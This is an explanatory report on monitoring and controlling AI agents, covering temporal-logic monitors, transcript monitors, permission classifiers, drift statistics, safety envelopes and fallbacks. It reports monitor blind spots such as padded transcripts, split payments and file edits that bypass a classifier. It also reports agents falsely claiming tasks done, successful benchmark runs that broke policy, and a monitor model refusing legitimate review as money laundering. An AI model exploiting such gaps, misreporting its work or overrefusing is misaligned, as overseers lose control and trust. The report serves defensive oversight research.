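An overseer can give a language model the whole record and ask whether anything is wrong, instead of writing a rule for every dangerous combination. Alamdari and colleagues tested this approach on rules about the order and timing of events, and compared it with a method that splits the task between a language model and a program. In the split method, the model only labels each step with simple facts, such as "invoice received". The program then applies the rule, which the researchers write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

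After each step, the program reduces the rule to what the agent still has to do. For example, "pick something up and later put it down" becomes "put it down" once the agent has picked something up. The program then reports whether the agent has satisfied the rule, violated it, or done neither yet. For the invoice rule, it always reports "neither yet".

The records came from agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked in a text game and took measurements in a simulated laboratory, under rules such as "deliver package 2 before package 1". With labels from small models, the program detected violations better than the largest models did when they judged the records by themselves. Giving those judges a correct list of facts for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests that their main difficulty was connecting events over time. The comparison gives the program an advantage, because the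 researchers also used it, with perfect labels, to establish the right answers. In the truck records, the models' labels were right at most 79% of the time.

To isolate the effect of time, Alamdari and colleagues generated random events, such as seeing a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether one event had eventually followed another. They varied the gap between the two from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models started to do worse at a gap of about 10 steps and fell almost to chance. The strongest models handled this simple question, but they also got worse with distance when the rule had many branches, and they did worse when they had to check up to 20 such rules at once.

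The models in these experiments included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, and none could use tools. A current model with tools might write a short program to check the sequence, but that would be much the same division of labour that Alamdari and colleagues recommend.

Their program can also sample what the agent might do over the next three steps and intervene if a violation looks likely. It can remind the agent of the rule, choose the most compliant of five proposed actions, or let a model told only to follow the rules take the step. In every combination of model and environment, at least one of these measures reduced violations without much loss in the agent's performance.

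Long records also cause trouble when the rule has little to do with timing. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, used a simulated banking task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. Monitors saw the agent's tool calls and the results, but not its reasoning, and rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The researchers made pairs of transcripts that differed only in a violation, padded many of them with irrelevant searches and calculated

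suspicion gap = average score of malicious transcripts − average score of harmless ones

The violations included a payment to an address one letter away from the right one and a forbidden transfer of $9,500 that the agent had split into three of $3,100. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only looking for suspicious behaviour, the gap between its scores for transcripts with and without violations was close to zero. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes gave harmless transcripts higher scores than those with violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave no score for split payments because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. It refused to answer in every case up to 40,000 tokens.

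Yang and colleagues then had one model extract the relevant facts into a ledger, and another judge the ledger without seeing the transcript. For most types of violation, this raised Sonnet's gap on the longest transcripts to more than 1.5. It also ended the refusals, but the first model sometimes described split payments so neutrally that the judge found little wrong with them. The improvement probably overstates the benefit of a ledger in practice, because the researchers tailored the extraction prompt to each type of violation but gave the ordinary monitor only a general instruction.

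### Approval by people and by models

Coding agents originally asked the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier figures. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a direct test reported by the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate didn't fall. Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so people may still be useful reviewers when they have fewer and larger decisions to make.

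One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little damage. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure every new capability. In auto mode, the classifier starts with more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as destroying data or weakening security, and a list of exceptions. It also needs information about which systems belong to the user's organisation, and by default it treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Vorwerck says that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

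The classifier has two stages, and the technology blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's error rates for the first stage alone and for the full system:

| Error | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses an action beyond what the user wanted (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses an attempt to send out private data (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

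The full system raises far fewer false alarms but misses about three times as many dangerous actions. This may be a good trade-off for a programmer, since a tool that wrongly blocked one in twelve harmless calls would soon be unbearable. It is a worse trade-off when a single missed action could do serious damage.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to change computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. These cases are harder than everyday work, so the figure doesn't estimate auto mode's general performance. But some of the misses happened because the agent made risky changes by editing files, and those edits never went to the classifier, whereas a reference monitor must check every request. Pik (2026), writing for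 a security company, argues that a classifier that is only probably right needs fixed controls alongside it.

Guaranteeing a low miss rate takes many example attacks. Ray had 23 language models judge 132 instructions, 35 of them from attackers, and set each model's threshold to guarantee that it would miss no more than 5% of attacks. At those thresholds, every model blocked every instruction, largely because the test included so few attacks. Ray used half of them to set the thresholds, and the method can't certify a 5% miss rate from so few examples, even for a judge that catches them all.

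Tests on recorded actions also leave out what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. Ray therefore ran a small agent on 949 tasks with and without a monitor. Without one, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict monitor reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected the agent's work, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction from 45 was not statistically significant.

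In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient monitor, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray concludes that blocking changes what the agent does next. After a refusal, the agent may try a different action, and that action can do the damage.

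## Measuring slow changes in the environment

Consequence monitoring can reveal damage no matter which actions the agent takes, so it is well suited to detecting harm that builds up from many steps that each look acceptable.

Suppose an agent orders a company's office supplies and comes to favour a supplier that delivers quickly but charges slightly too much. No single order looks wrong. The overseer would go through six steps to catch the overspending.

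1. Choose a variable to measure, such as the cost of each order.
2. Record a baseline, which consists of the normal average and the usual variation around it.
3. Take readings, in this case one for every order.
4. Test whether the readings show a lasting drift or only noise.
5. If they show a drift, find out whether the agent caused it.
6. Respond by correcting the agent, pausing it or switching to a fallback. If the change turns out to be legitimate, record a new baseline.

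All this assumes that the agent can't falsify the readings.

### Choosing the variables

Cost is an obvious thing to measure for a purchasing agent, but a complicated system may have thousands of measurable features. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) choose which to monitor by working backwards from the accidents they want to prevent. They apply an established safety method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to a car's automatic emergency brake. The brake warns the driver when the car gets too close to something, then brakes partially in two stages, and finally fully.

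One loss to prevent is an injury in a collision, and one hazard that could lead to it is being too close to the car in front. The analysts list the control actions that could create this hazard, such as braking too late, too weakly or too briefly. Context matters because braking that is early enough on a dry road may be too late on snow. The analysts then look for possible causes of each unsafe action and simulate them to find where the car goes from a safe state to an unsafe one.

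A car might brake late because of a bad radar reading, a delayed message between components or an error in the controller's calculations. Gautham and colleagues therefore place monitors at three levels. A data monitor checks the readings from sensors and actuators, a network monitor checks messages for delays and faults, and a functional monitor checks whether the controller's outputs fit its inputs. The network monitor can detect a delayed message before the distance to the next car becomes dangerous.

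For the purchasing agent, similar early signs might be errors in the catalogue it consults or a growing gap between the cheapest quote and the one it accepts. These signs are more specific than total spending, but total spending would rise whatever the cause, so it makes sense to measure both.

### Slow variables and rare readings

Any variable can seem to change slowly when an overseer measures it only once a week, so the overseer should check how much a single action can change it.

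| Variable | What one action can do | Is it slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Use up the whole budget | Only if each order has a cap |
| Permissions granted | Give someone full control of a system | No, even if the number of permissions grows slowly |
| Data leaving a network | Start a transfer that fills the connection | No |
| Load on a service | Start a faulty loop that overloads it in seconds | No |
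| Error rate | Break every request with one bad update | Only when the cause is gradual, such as ageing data |
| Room temperature | Start a rise that takes many minutes | Yes |
| Level of a large water tank | Open a valve that drains it over hours | Yes |
| Pressure in a closed pipe | Cause a surge by shutting a valve | No |

To check whether readings are frequent enough, the overseer can multiply the fastest plausible rate of change by the time between readings. In the server room, this comes to only 1 °C for readings five minutes apart. By contrast, a network connection of one gigabit per second can carry 7.5 gigabytes in a minute and almost 11 terabytes in a day. Even if the daily total of outgoing data had risen slowly for months, the entire customer database could be sent out between one daily reading and the next.

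An overseer can slow a fast-changing variable by limiting the agent's actions. If an action check caps each order at $500 and allows 30 orders a day, the purchasing agent can't spend more than $15,000 between daily readings.

### Recording a baseline

The baseline should come from a period before the agent took over, or one when the overseer has good reason to think the agent was working properly. Otherwise the baseline may include the drift the overseer wants to detect. It also has to reflect ordinary differences between readings. For example, the overseer can keep separate baselines for printer paper and office chairs, or compare each order with the expected price of its contents.

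Even a clean baseline gives only an estimate of the normal variation. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, simulates 10,000 estimates of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. Half the estimates were too low, and a tenth were less than 90% of the true value. An overseer who underestimates the normal variation will set the alarm limits too close to the average and get more false alarms than planned.

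Wider limits can compensate for this. In one of the textbook's examples, the baseline has 100 readings and the test uses a weighted average of past readings. Widening the limits by about 15% in that example makes it 90% likely that false alarms will be at least as rare as intended, and delays the detection of a real change only slightly.

### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose a standard order costs $200 on average, with a standard deviation of $20, and the agent starts to pay $220 on average. An order for $220 is normal, and even one for $240 is not very unusual, so the evidence of the change is a long run of orders that are slightly too expensive.

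The cumulative-sum test adds up this evidence. For each reading *x*, it calculates the distance from the normal mean μ in standard deviations σ:

*y* = (*x* − μ) ÷ σ

It then adds *y* to a running total *C*, subtracts an allowance *k*, and resets the total to zero if it would be negative:

new *C* = max(0, old *C* + *y* − *k*)

The test raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the allowance for the purchasing agent is $10 per order and the threshold is $100, so the overseer adds up the amounts by which orders exceed $210.

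| Order | Cost | Difference from $210 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $185 | −$25 | $0 |
| 2 | $215 | +$5 | $5 |
| 3 | $230 | +$20 | $25 |
| 4 | $195 | −$15 | $10 |
| 5 | $240 | +$30 | $40 |
| 6 | $205 | −$5 | $35 |
| 7 | $235 | +$25 | $60 |
| 8 | $220 | +$10 | $70 |
| 9 | $210 | $0 | $70 |
| 10 | $245 | +$35 | $105 |

The tenth order sets off the alarm, although no order was more than $45 above the normal average. Without the reset after the first order, the agent would have started with a $25 credit, and a long run of cheap orders could have built up enough credit to hide a lot of later overspending.

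The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, explains that the best allowance is half the shift the overseer wants to detect. No other test with the same rate of false alarms finds a shift of that size faster, on average. The reason is that, for normally distributed readings, the logarithm of how much more likely a reading is after a shift of δ standard deviations than before it is

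δ × (*y* − δ/2)

A reading therefore counts as evidence of the shift only if it exceeds the normal mean by more than δ/2. This allowance is 0.5 standard deviations for a shift of one standard deviation.

Tables from SAS, a statistical software company, give the average number of readings before an alarm. For the purchasing agent, multiplying this number by the overcharge gives the approximate loss, shown in the table below.

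| Average overcharge per order | Shift in standard deviations | Orders before an alarm | Overspending by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 931 (false alarm) | None |
| $5 | 0.25 | 142 | $710 |
| $10 | 0.5 | 38 | $380 |
| $20 | 1 | 10 | $210 |

At 30 orders a day, the overseer would get a false alarm about once a month. If the test also checked for suspiciously cheap orders, false alarms would come twice as often, once every 465 orders.

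The smaller overcharges cost the company more, because they last much longer before the test finds them. An overseer worried about them can choose a smaller allowance. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8, the test finds a $5 overcharge after 84 orders on average instead of 142, but false alarms come every 737 orders instead of every 931.

A simpler test checks each reading separately and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this test takes about 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 155 to detect a shift half that size. It also raises a false alarm every 370 readings, compared with every 465 for the two-sided cumulative-sum test. But the simpler test detects shifts of three or more standard deviations slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

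These figures assume that readings vary independently, which may be roughly true of orders but is not true of temperatures. If a room is warm now, it will probably still be warm in five minutes, so a single chance fluctuation could push the total up over several readings. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, which outlines an international standard for these tests, lists both this kind of dependence and outliers as special situations. An outlier such as a legitimate order for $320 would set off the purchasing alarm by itself.

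### Finding the cause

An alarm means that the readings have probably changed, but it doesn't explain why. To find the cause, the overseer can start by checking what else happened when the total began to rise, though this dates the change only roughly. In an example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean rises at the eighth reading and the alarm comes at the twelfth, but the total has been above zero since the second. An overseer who dated the change from the second reading would look for a cause six readings too early.

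Comparing several sources of data can help more. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of an automated system that bans accounts for spreading propaganda. An opponent could feed it misleading examples so that it learns to ban innocent users. A statistical test might detect a change in the suspected accounts' behaviour and stop the system until someone could review it. If the same change appeared in many other data sources, the reviewer might conclude that it was part of a broader shift and not an attack.

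Similarly, if other customers' prices rose when the purchasing agent's did, the supplier probably raised its prices. If only the agent's prices rose, the overseer has more reason to suspect the agent, though someone might have changed its instructions. For stronger evidence, staff could place a randomly chosen half of the orders for two weeks and check whether the agent paid more than they did for the same goods.

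After the overseer corrects and restarts the agent, the problem may remain. The textbook describes the precaution of starting the running total at half the threshold instead of zero. In a two-sided test, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 readings to 6, but false alarms come every 430 readings instead of every 465.

### Safety envelopes

Manheim proposes a way for people to oversee systems that act too fast for anyone to approve each decision. The system may act freely inside a safety envelope, a set of limits within which its behaviour should be safe. Manheim discusses three ways of setting these limits.

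For some systems, engineers can prove that the limits are safe. Under one model for self-driving cars, each car may drive in any way as long as it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop without hitting it, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car follows the model's rules, none will collide. But a proof like this requires complete knowledge of how the system behaves.

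Financial markets use a cruder limit called a circuit breaker, which restricts how far a price can move, without any model of why it is moving. It can stop a crash from getting worse, but it gives a much weaker guarantee, and traders can still cause trouble within the limit.

Manheim proposes a dynamic safety envelope as a compromise. Automated tests check for changes in the environment, and people adjust the limits when conditions change. People don't have to approve each decision, so they can work at human speed. In the server room, the temperature limit might normally be 26 °C, but 24 °C while one chiller is under repair. Someone other than the agent's owner, such as a regulator, could set the limits.

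Manheim knew of no existing system of this kind in 2018, and he presents the idea as a stopgap that might make systems marginally safer. Its main weakness is that it relies on whoever adjusts the limits to recognise which changes are legitimate. If the room gets slightly warmer each month and the overseer keeps treating the latest temperature as normal, the limits will rise along with the harmful warming.

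### Scoring the final state

Researchers who test agents have long measured effects instead of actions. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, have an agent handle customer service requests for a shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks whether the agent told the customer everything necessary:

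score = (database correct) × (required information given)

Each part is 0 or 1. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much she would save in two different ways. To pass, the agent must record that return, make no other changes and include the numbers 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies. It can otherwise converse and look up information in any way.

This method catches failures that are missing from the agent's own report. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent's call succeeded, and the agent confidently reported that the reply was off. But it had stored text in a true-or-false field, and because the software treats any text as true, the reply stayed on. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes scoring programs, gives the database priority over the conversation whenever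 both bear on a requirement, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

The final state doesn't show how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get full marks after issuing a return without the customer confirmation their rules require. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often successful runs involve violations such as breaking company policy, inventing prices or ignoring the customer's wishes. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check the full transcripts. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. On the shop tasks, when success also required following all the rules, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead of Mistral.

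Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes on the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94%, but their measure treats every violation as equally serious. The same caution applies to *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which found violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. In most of the violations across all of Claude's runs, it messaged the customer and called a tool at the same time, which broke the rules but didn't necessarily affect anyone.

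Final-state scoring can also fail to tell a good result from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues tested the scoring of 146 τ²-bench tasks on runs known to be right or wrong. It worked fully on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but accepted at least one run that left out a necessary step or got a detail slightly wrong. The correct solution to the remaining 24 left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing also left it in the right state, and got full marks on 23 of them. Someone overseeing a live agent has the same difficulty, since unchanged records could mean that the agent correctly refused a refund or that it had crashed.

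The timing of the measurement matters too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function reset the database to replay the correct solution and never restored it. A separate program that scored the agent afterwards read the correct solution's results instead of the agent's, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed.

Some benchmarks measure more than the intended result. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, also checks for unintended changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) adds checks of the agent's final response in 30 cases where the database alone can't show whether the agent met a requirement. These checks help, but they still depend on knowing what the right result is. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one result was possible.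 Someone overseeing a live purchasing agent usually has only a normal range for comparison.

### Unmeasured effects, shared environments and delayed harm

An agent can cause harm in a part of the world that nobody measures. The purchasing agent could return to a normal cost per order but place twice as many orders, and a monitor that tracked only the cost per order would miss the change. Hazard analysis can suggest more variables to measure, and checks for unintended changes can cover records that the task shouldn't affect.

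Overseers could also restrict where the agent can act. If an agent in a power plant can use only the plant's controls, a gradual route to serious harm will probably affect something the plant's instruments measure. But this works only while the agent stays within those limits. If it can get out in a few actions, there may be no gradual change to detect, and its later effects will happen where the overseer has no instruments.

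When many agents share an environment, it is harder to tell which one caused a change. Suppose ten purchasing agents each place one order a day, and one starts to overcharge by $20. This raises the daily average by $2, which is roughly a third of its standard deviation of about $6.30 if the orders are independent. If the overseer tests only the daily average, finding the overcharge would take between 38 and 142 days, and the overseer still wouldn't know which agent was responsible. Testing each agent separately would find the overcharge in about 10 days and identify the agent, but false alarms would come roughly every three months instead of every two and a half years.

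Separate tests for each agent require records that connect each effect with one agent. This is easy for orders placed from separate accounts, but not for heat in a shared room. If two agents each switch off a different chiller, the room may overheat even though either action alone would have been harmless. The overseer could pause the agents one at a time to see what changes, but in this case both would appear responsible. A limit on their combined effect would protect the room without anyone having to decide which agent was to blame.

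Harm may also appear only after the overseer has stopped measuring. τ-bench checks the database as soon as the conversation ends, so it can't detect a problem that would appear a week later. Measuring for longer would reveal more of these problems, but the agent might have repeated the mistake many times by then, and other events would make each problem's cause harder to establish.

Measuring an earlier sign of the same harm is better where one exists. If the purchasing agent signs a three-year contract with a low price for the first year, monthly spending will look normal until the price rises. An overseer who records the contract's full cost when the agent signs it will see the problem immediately. Vibration in a chiller may warn of worn parts before they fail. Where nobody knows of an earlier sign, preventing the harm requires checking the action before the agent takes it.

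## How late an overseer can still intervene

A measurement can prevent harm only if the overseer still has time to act on it. The overseer has to receive the measurement, decide what to do and bring the system under control while the environment keeps changing.

### The latest workable alarm

Suppose the server-room agent has switched off two chillers, so the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute. The servers suffer damage at 35 °C, and the thermometer reports every five minutes. A technician needs ten minutes to check an alarm and decide to override the agent, and the restarted chillers take another twelve minutes to stop the warming.

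In the worst case, the temperature passes the alarm level just after a reading. It then keeps rising for 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 minutes, so

peak = alarm level + rate × (sensing delay + decision time + recovery time)

The peak must not exceed the damage limit, which gives the condition for a workable alarm:

alarm level ≤ damage limit − rate × (sensing delay + decision time + recovery time)

In the server room, the alarm can be set no higher than 35 − 0.2 × 27 = 29.6 °C. At that setting, the technician could first hear of the problem at 30.6 °C and restart the chillers at 32.6 °C, and the room would peak at 35 °C.

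The alarm level must also be above the room's normal temperature, or the alarm would go off constantly. That temperature is 22 °C, which leaves a wide range of possible levels. An alarm at 26 °C would leave an intervention window of 33 minutes, which is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. The technician needs 15 of those minutes for sensing and deciding, and the other 18 are a safety margin.

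Now suppose the agent switches off all three chillers and the room warms by 0.5 °C a minute. The latest alarm level is then 35 − 0.5 × 27 = 21.5 °C, which is below the normal temperature. A temperature alarm would come too late, because the room goes from normal to damaging in 26 minutes and the response takes 27. The overseer has to check the command before it reaches the chillers.

The overseer could instead speed up the response. If software restarted the chillers without waiting for the technician, the response would take 17 minutes, and any alarm level up to 26.5 °C would work. An overseer can also keep an alarm usable by checking the agent's actions. For example, a rule that one chiller must always stay on would limit warming to 0.2 °C a minute, and the agent could otherwise act freely until the temperature alarm went off.

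The fastest change an overseer can stop after an alarm is the gap between normal operation and the damage limit, divided by the response time. Here that is 13 °C ÷ 27 minutes, or about 0.48 °C a minute. If busy afternoons regularly take the room to 24 °C, the rate falls to about 0.41 °C a minute.

All this depends on using the fastest plausible rate of warming rather than the usual one. If the overseer sets the alarm at 29.6 °C and the room then warms by 0.5 °C a minute, it could reach 43.1 °C before the chillers stop the rise. The sensing delay also has to include the time for any extra readings a statistical test needs to tell a drift from noise.

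### The recoverable set

Whether an overseer can still protect the servers depends on how fast the room is warming as well as on its temperature. If the room is at 30 °C and warming by 0.2 °C a minute, restarting the chillers now limits the peak to 32.4 °C. If it is warming by 0.5 °C a minute, it will peak at 36 °C even if the chillers restart now, so it is already too late to protect the servers, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

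The recoverable set consists of the states from which a fallback can still keep the system out of harm. For the server room, a state has two parts, the temperature *T* and the warming rate *r*, and it is recoverable if

*T* + 12*r* ≤ 35

Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction for machines in general. They separate the states that meet the safety limits now from the smaller set in which a controller can keep meeting them forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the first set but not the second.

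In a simplified version of this example, the car can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. It can stop within a distance *d* only if its speed is no more than √(2*d*). The limit is 4 metres per second at eight metres from the wall and 2 metres per second at two metres. A car travelling at 3 metres per second two metres from the wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

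The recoverable set also depends on the fallback. If one chiller breaks down, restarting the others may take longer to stop the temperature rising, so some states are no longer recoverable even though the thermometer shows nothing unusual. Similarly, an agent that deletes a company's only backup hasn't destroyed any working records, but the company may be unable to undo the next mistake.

A monitor that looks only for broken rules can therefore be too late. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that by the time a monitor detects that a physical system is about to break a rule, the violation may be unavoidable. The alarm has to go off far enough before the edge of the recoverable set to allow for the delay in sensing and deciding.

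### Switching to a fallback

Control engineers use the term runtime assurance for software that monitors a running system and overrides unsafe commands. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture.

1. The main controller proposes a command. Nobody has to prove that this controller is safe.
2. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if it had to take over.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
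4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the fallback.

The designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. They could return it as soon as the system is safely inside the boundary again, but the main controller may immediately steer back towards the boundary, and the rapid switching can wear out equipment. They could instead leave the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person finding out why the system approached the boundary. This seems better for an AI agent whose reasons for approaching the boundary are unknown.

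For the check in step 2, engineers can compute the boundary of the recoverable set in advance. For the server room, this might be a table of the fastest acceptable warming rate at each temperature, which a program can look up instantly. But for a complicated system, the calculation may be impossible. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers usually have to settle for a smaller set that they can prove safe, so the fallback takes over earlier than it needs to.

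Engineers can instead have software simulate, at each check while the system runs, what would happen if the fallback took over now. The main controller may continue if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state already known to be safe. In the server room, the software would simulate restarting all the chillers and check that the temperature peaks below 35 °C and then settles at a level the chillers can maintain.

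This method requires simulating only one course of events, and it is easy to adapt. If a chiller is under repair, the engineers can change one setting in the simulation instead of recalculating a whole boundary. But the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. The two methods can work together, because with a larger set of known safe states, the fallback has less far to go to reach one, so the simulation is shorter.

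Abate and colleagues developed a version in which the main controller may leave the region where the fallback is known to work, but only if it first proposes a sequence of commands that leads back there in simulation. The software carries out the first command, stores the rest and asks for a new sequence at the next step. If the controller can't supply one that leads back, the software carries out the stored commands and then hands control to the fallback.

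Under this arrangement, the server-room agent could switch off two chillers for a few minutes only if it also submitted the commands to switch them back on. If the agent then failed to switch them on, the software would do it, which covers a failure that ordinary action checks miss. The method needs a model that can predict a plan's effects, which is much easier to build for a room's temperature than for people's replies to an email.

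### Ground collision avoidance in aircraft

The system that rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016 is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the company developed it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014. It combines navigation data, a digital terrain map and information on how the aircraft performs.

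Auto GCAS projects the path of its own escape manoeuvre rather than the aircraft's current path. In this manoeuvre, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system takes over when the escape path, with a safety buffer added, would meet the terrain. The pilot stays in control, however steep the dive, as long as the escape would still clear the buffer.

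The F-16 always uses this one manoeuvre, although a computer could calculate a different escape for each situation. A fixed manoeuvre needs little computing power, and engineers could verify it in advance. Pilots trust it because it resembles what they learn in training. Designs for some other aircraft include several manoeuvres, and a popular rule is to wait until only one would still work and then use it.

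The late intervention was deliberate. Hobbs and colleagues list the high-level requirements, in order of priority, as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order proved critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them without its protection.

The designers therefore had to find out by what point an alert pilot would have reacted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and began a hard recovery when they felt it was time. The designers measured how much time was left until a recovery, if started then, would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

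Nobody could approve a recovery in 1.5 seconds, so the decision has to be automatic. In the 2016 incident, the student was unconscious when his instructor, watching from another aircraft, first ordered him to recover as he passed through 12,500 feet. The instructor was making his third call, at 9,000 feet, when Auto GCAS took over. He had noticed the danger in time, but he could only talk to the student and had no way to control the aircraft himself.

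According to NASA, the system warns the pilot and, if the pilot doesn't react, locks the controls, performs the recovery and hands control back once the aircraft is clear. Lockheed Martin adds that the pilot can override it. The system stays inactive during landings and mid-air refuelling, and whenever a component it relies on has failed. Faulty navigation data could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

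JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company's own page gives the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014.

The totals depend on what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* describes one of the disputed cases, in which the pilot heard the warning and recovered without any automatic manoeuvre. The Safety Center counted it because he was disoriented and would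 probably have flown too low or hit the water without the warning.

The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which cause three quarters of F-16 deaths. This is a developer's estimate, and a list of successful rescues can't confirm it because it omits failures and unnecessary interventions. Still, a dozen saved aircraft are good evidence that a very late fallback can work.

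An aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system works in conditions that few AI agents share. The main hazard is the ground, the system has a map of it, and one manoeuvre gets the aircraft away from it in most situations. An office agent can do harm in many unrelated ways, and no single command would stop all of them. Overseers of such agents often rely on being able to undo what the agent has done.

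### Speed and reversibility

How quickly harm develops doesn't determine whether anyone can reverse it, since some instant changes are easy to undo and some slow ones are permanent.

| Event | Speed | Reversible? | Latest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrites a file that has a backup | Instant | Yes | After the action, while the backup exists |
| The agent emails customer records to a stranger | Instant | No | Before the action |
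| The server room warms to 28 °C | Slow | Yes | At the latest workable alarm level |
| Constant restarts wear out a chiller | Slow | No | Before the wear causes a breakdown |

An overseer who classifies actions only by how quickly they take effect would group the first two events together, although one needs approval in advance and the other may not.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *GoEX*, an early system for language-model agents, around the ability to undo actions. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that it is often much easier to let the agent act and then judge the result, provided that the user can reverse a bad result or be confident that the damage is limited.

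The software undoes actions by restoring a state it saved earlier. Before the agent deletes an email, for example, the software can keep a copy. Saving the state before every action would use a lot of computing resources, so the software can group related actions and save one checkpoint for each group. A user can also ask the software to restore the state from before the first step if any step of a task fails.

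Patil and colleagues proposed using permissions to limit the damage from irreversible actions. An agent might be allowed to read emails but not send them. How much to permit depends on the risk the user will accept. Someone might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address, but not want the agent to have access to a bank account.

### Later systems for undoing an agent's work

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that pairs each of an agent's actions with a declared action that undoes it. The software logs key events, and if the task fails beyond repair, it undoes the logged actions starting with the most recent, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the purchasing agent had opened an account with a supplier, ordered chairs and booked a delivery, the software would cancel the delivery, then cancel the order, and then close the account.

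Earlier systems relied on the language model to reason its way out of a failure, whereas this one uses a program to recover. However, the program starts only when a task fails. If the agent completes a purchase but buys the wrong chairs, someone still has to notice the mistake.

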